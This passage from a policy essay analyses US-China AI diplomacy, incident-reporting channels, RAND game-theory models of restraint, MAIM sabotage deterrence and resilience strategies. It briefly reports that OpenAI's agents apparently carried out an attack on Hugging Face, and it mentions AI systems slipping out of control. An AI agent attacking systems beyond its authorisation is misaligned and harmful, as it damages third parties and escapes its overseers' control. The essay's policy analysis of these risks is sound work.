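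On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi again called there for cooperation on AI safety and human control.

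Bessent described a firmer result. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him alongside a summary from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi speaks only of security risks and human control in general. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a formal session in November or whether the incident channel is working. The leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

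### What talks can make common knowledge

An incident channel is most useful for showing that an incident was an accident. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers, and Beijing at first thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If Washington reports 90% of accidents before the victim has traced them, but would report only 10% of its own attacks that early, a prompt report raises the probability Beijing assigns to an accident from 50% to 90%.

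Silence would lower that belief to 10%. Once the two governments have a working channel, an accident that Washington fails to report will look more suspicious than it would have without one. Triolo's point about domestic reporting matters here because a government can't give prompt warning of something that its own company hasn't noticed. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

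The channel would also be hard to combine with covert sabotage. MAIM's covert attacks work best if the victim blames faulty equipment, so a government that ruined a rival's training run would have to say nothing or lie when the rival asked about it. If the rival later found out, it would have less reason to believe the next report of an accident.

Talks could help with definitions too. If both countries learned to run the same tests, they could at least mean the same thing when they discussed how much research a model can do by itself. When Trump and Xi publicly endorse human control, each knows that the other has said it and that the other knows this. But they still don't know whether both governments fear losing control of AI enough to slow down, because a government gives up nothing by making the statement, and it would be popular whether or not the government had that fear.

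Talks are least useful for establishing the facts that MAIM most depends on. If Washington asked about a secret project, Beijing would deny having one whether or not it did. Likewise, Beijing could not learn from a meeting whether an American president would really order a strike, or what he would do with a decisive advantage. Statements on these subjects would be useful only if the other side could check them or if lying carried a real penalty.

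### When restraint becomes an equilibrium

Two game-theory studies from RAND ask when governments would hold back in the first place. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have each of two countries choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The letters have new meanings here:

- *A* is the value of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and *B* is the value of coming second.
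- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half.
- *c* is the harm that both countries suffer if either one accelerates.

Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to win. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from one half to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Joint restraint is an equilibrium only if *c* is larger than this gain.

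For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.3. Accelerating alone then adds 0.2 × 80, or 16 points, before subtracting the harm. The American payoff comes first in the table.

| | If the harm is 10 | If the harm is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Only the United States accelerates | 66, 34 | 51, 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50, 50 | 35, 35 |

With a harm of 10, the United States gains 6 points by accelerating while China holds back. China has the same incentive, so both race and each ends up with 50 points. With a harm of 25, accelerating alone loses 9 points, and joint restraint can last. But racing together remains an equilibrium however large the harm, because a country whose rival has accelerated will suffer the harm anyway and can improve its chance of winning by accelerating too.

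With these numbers, the formula makes holding back worthwhile if the chance that the rival does the same is at least 16/*c*, which is 64% when the harm *c* is 25 and 16% when it is 100. A government that takes the danger very seriously can therefore hold back on weak evidence about its rival, provided it thinks the rival also sees the danger. Inspections raise a country's confidence that its rival is holding back, and shared research on the danger would lower the confidence needed to hold back.

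Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Suppose the harm is 10, and these returns are 5 points each if both hold back, 4 each if both accelerate, and 7 for a country that accelerates alone. Restraint fails if each country must choose one pace permanently. If each can instead respond to the other's acceleration by accelerating in every later round, restraint lasts as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 59%.

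The prospect of a renewed race can restrain both sides without any threat of sabotage, but it loses its force when AGI is close, because little time remains to punish anyone. It also depends on each side noticing when the other accelerates, so Abraham and colleagues think cooperation needs ways to share information and verify that each country keeps its promises. Their model leaves out private information, so it can't show how much verification would be enough.

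Root is more pessimistic. In his basic game, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, yet each country's dominant policy is to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse, and only the shared risks mentioned earlier allow cooperation. Repeated play can support restraint in the other study but strengthens competition in Root's, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing policy from either.

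Root's mutual sabotage is what MAIM would look like if deterrence failed. Abecassis has seen something similar in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, where the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret and both kept developing AI more slowly. He had not yet seen sabotage stop AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

### Making second place survivable

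A country can also change the payoffs by making it less bad to come second. In the example with a harm of 10, suppose *B* rises from 20 to 60. Accelerating alone is then worth only 0.2 × 40, or 8 points, less than the harm, so joint restraint becomes an equilibrium. Resilience could raise *B* and also reduce the temptation to attack.

Mazarr makes it the centre of his alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

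- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and show restraint in using new AI capabilities.
- The United States learns as much as possible about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and about accidents and misuse.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind.
- It protects its AI facilities, infrastructure and population, so that an attacker could neither disable them at a stroke nor escape retaliation.

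Mazarr's proposal would limit attacks but let the race continue. He relies mainly on protection against attack, because he doesn't expect promises alone to achieve much when the two countries trust each other so little. He argues that MAIM has the logic of nuclear deterrence backwards, since nuclear peace came from making a first strike futile, while MAIM depends on first strikes that work.

Protection could help by raising the threshold in the rule for preventive attack. In the starting case, a government attacks if it thinks the rival's chance of success is above 30%. If the rival hardens its project until an attack has only a 30% chance of working, the threshold rises to 50%. If the government also protects its own society, so that it would lose 60 points rather than 100 if the rival succeeded, the threshold rises to about 83%. The government then needs much less precise knowledge of the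 rival's progress, because a modest error will no longer start a conflict.

Mazarr's proposal depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, and unevenly across fields. Neither country would then gain total control in a single moment, and each would have time to respond. He expects the more immediate danger to be a series of serious but separate incidents, such as AI-assisted attacks by criminals or systems that slip out of control. The intrusion into Hugging Face fits that expectation, although it is little evidence of whether the later stages will also be gradual. He accepts that leaders who believed in a sudden leap might still attack, even if they were wrong.

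Frelinger and Mueller published a related plan, the AGI Rideout strategy, in April 2026. It also draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attack, which should discourage attackers and keep American research going. It would also prepare ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, and to leave leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards. It doesn't try to win the race or slow it.

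Rideout rests on a different assumption from Mazarr's, that the country that reaches AGI second can counter the winner's weapons in time. It could work despite uncertainty about who will get there first, and perhaps about when. James Fearon's argument that nuclear forces would survive a rival's AI lead supports that assumption. Hendrycks and Khoja's scenario, in which one state develops weapons faster than others can counter them, contradicts it. A July 2026 RAND paper adds an economic reason for optimism. The value of AI also depends on how much of it remains after accidents, misuse and disruption, so a careful country might do better over time than one that got there first.

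Both strategies would be easier to start than an inspection regime, because a government can strengthen its own defences without a rival's permission. But they would make inspection harder. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing AI facilities while learning as much as possible about the other side's. If China took the same advice, both governments would know less about each other than they do now. That may be tolerable if AI advances gradually, but if it advanced suddenly, each government could face a rival project that it could not observe or stop.
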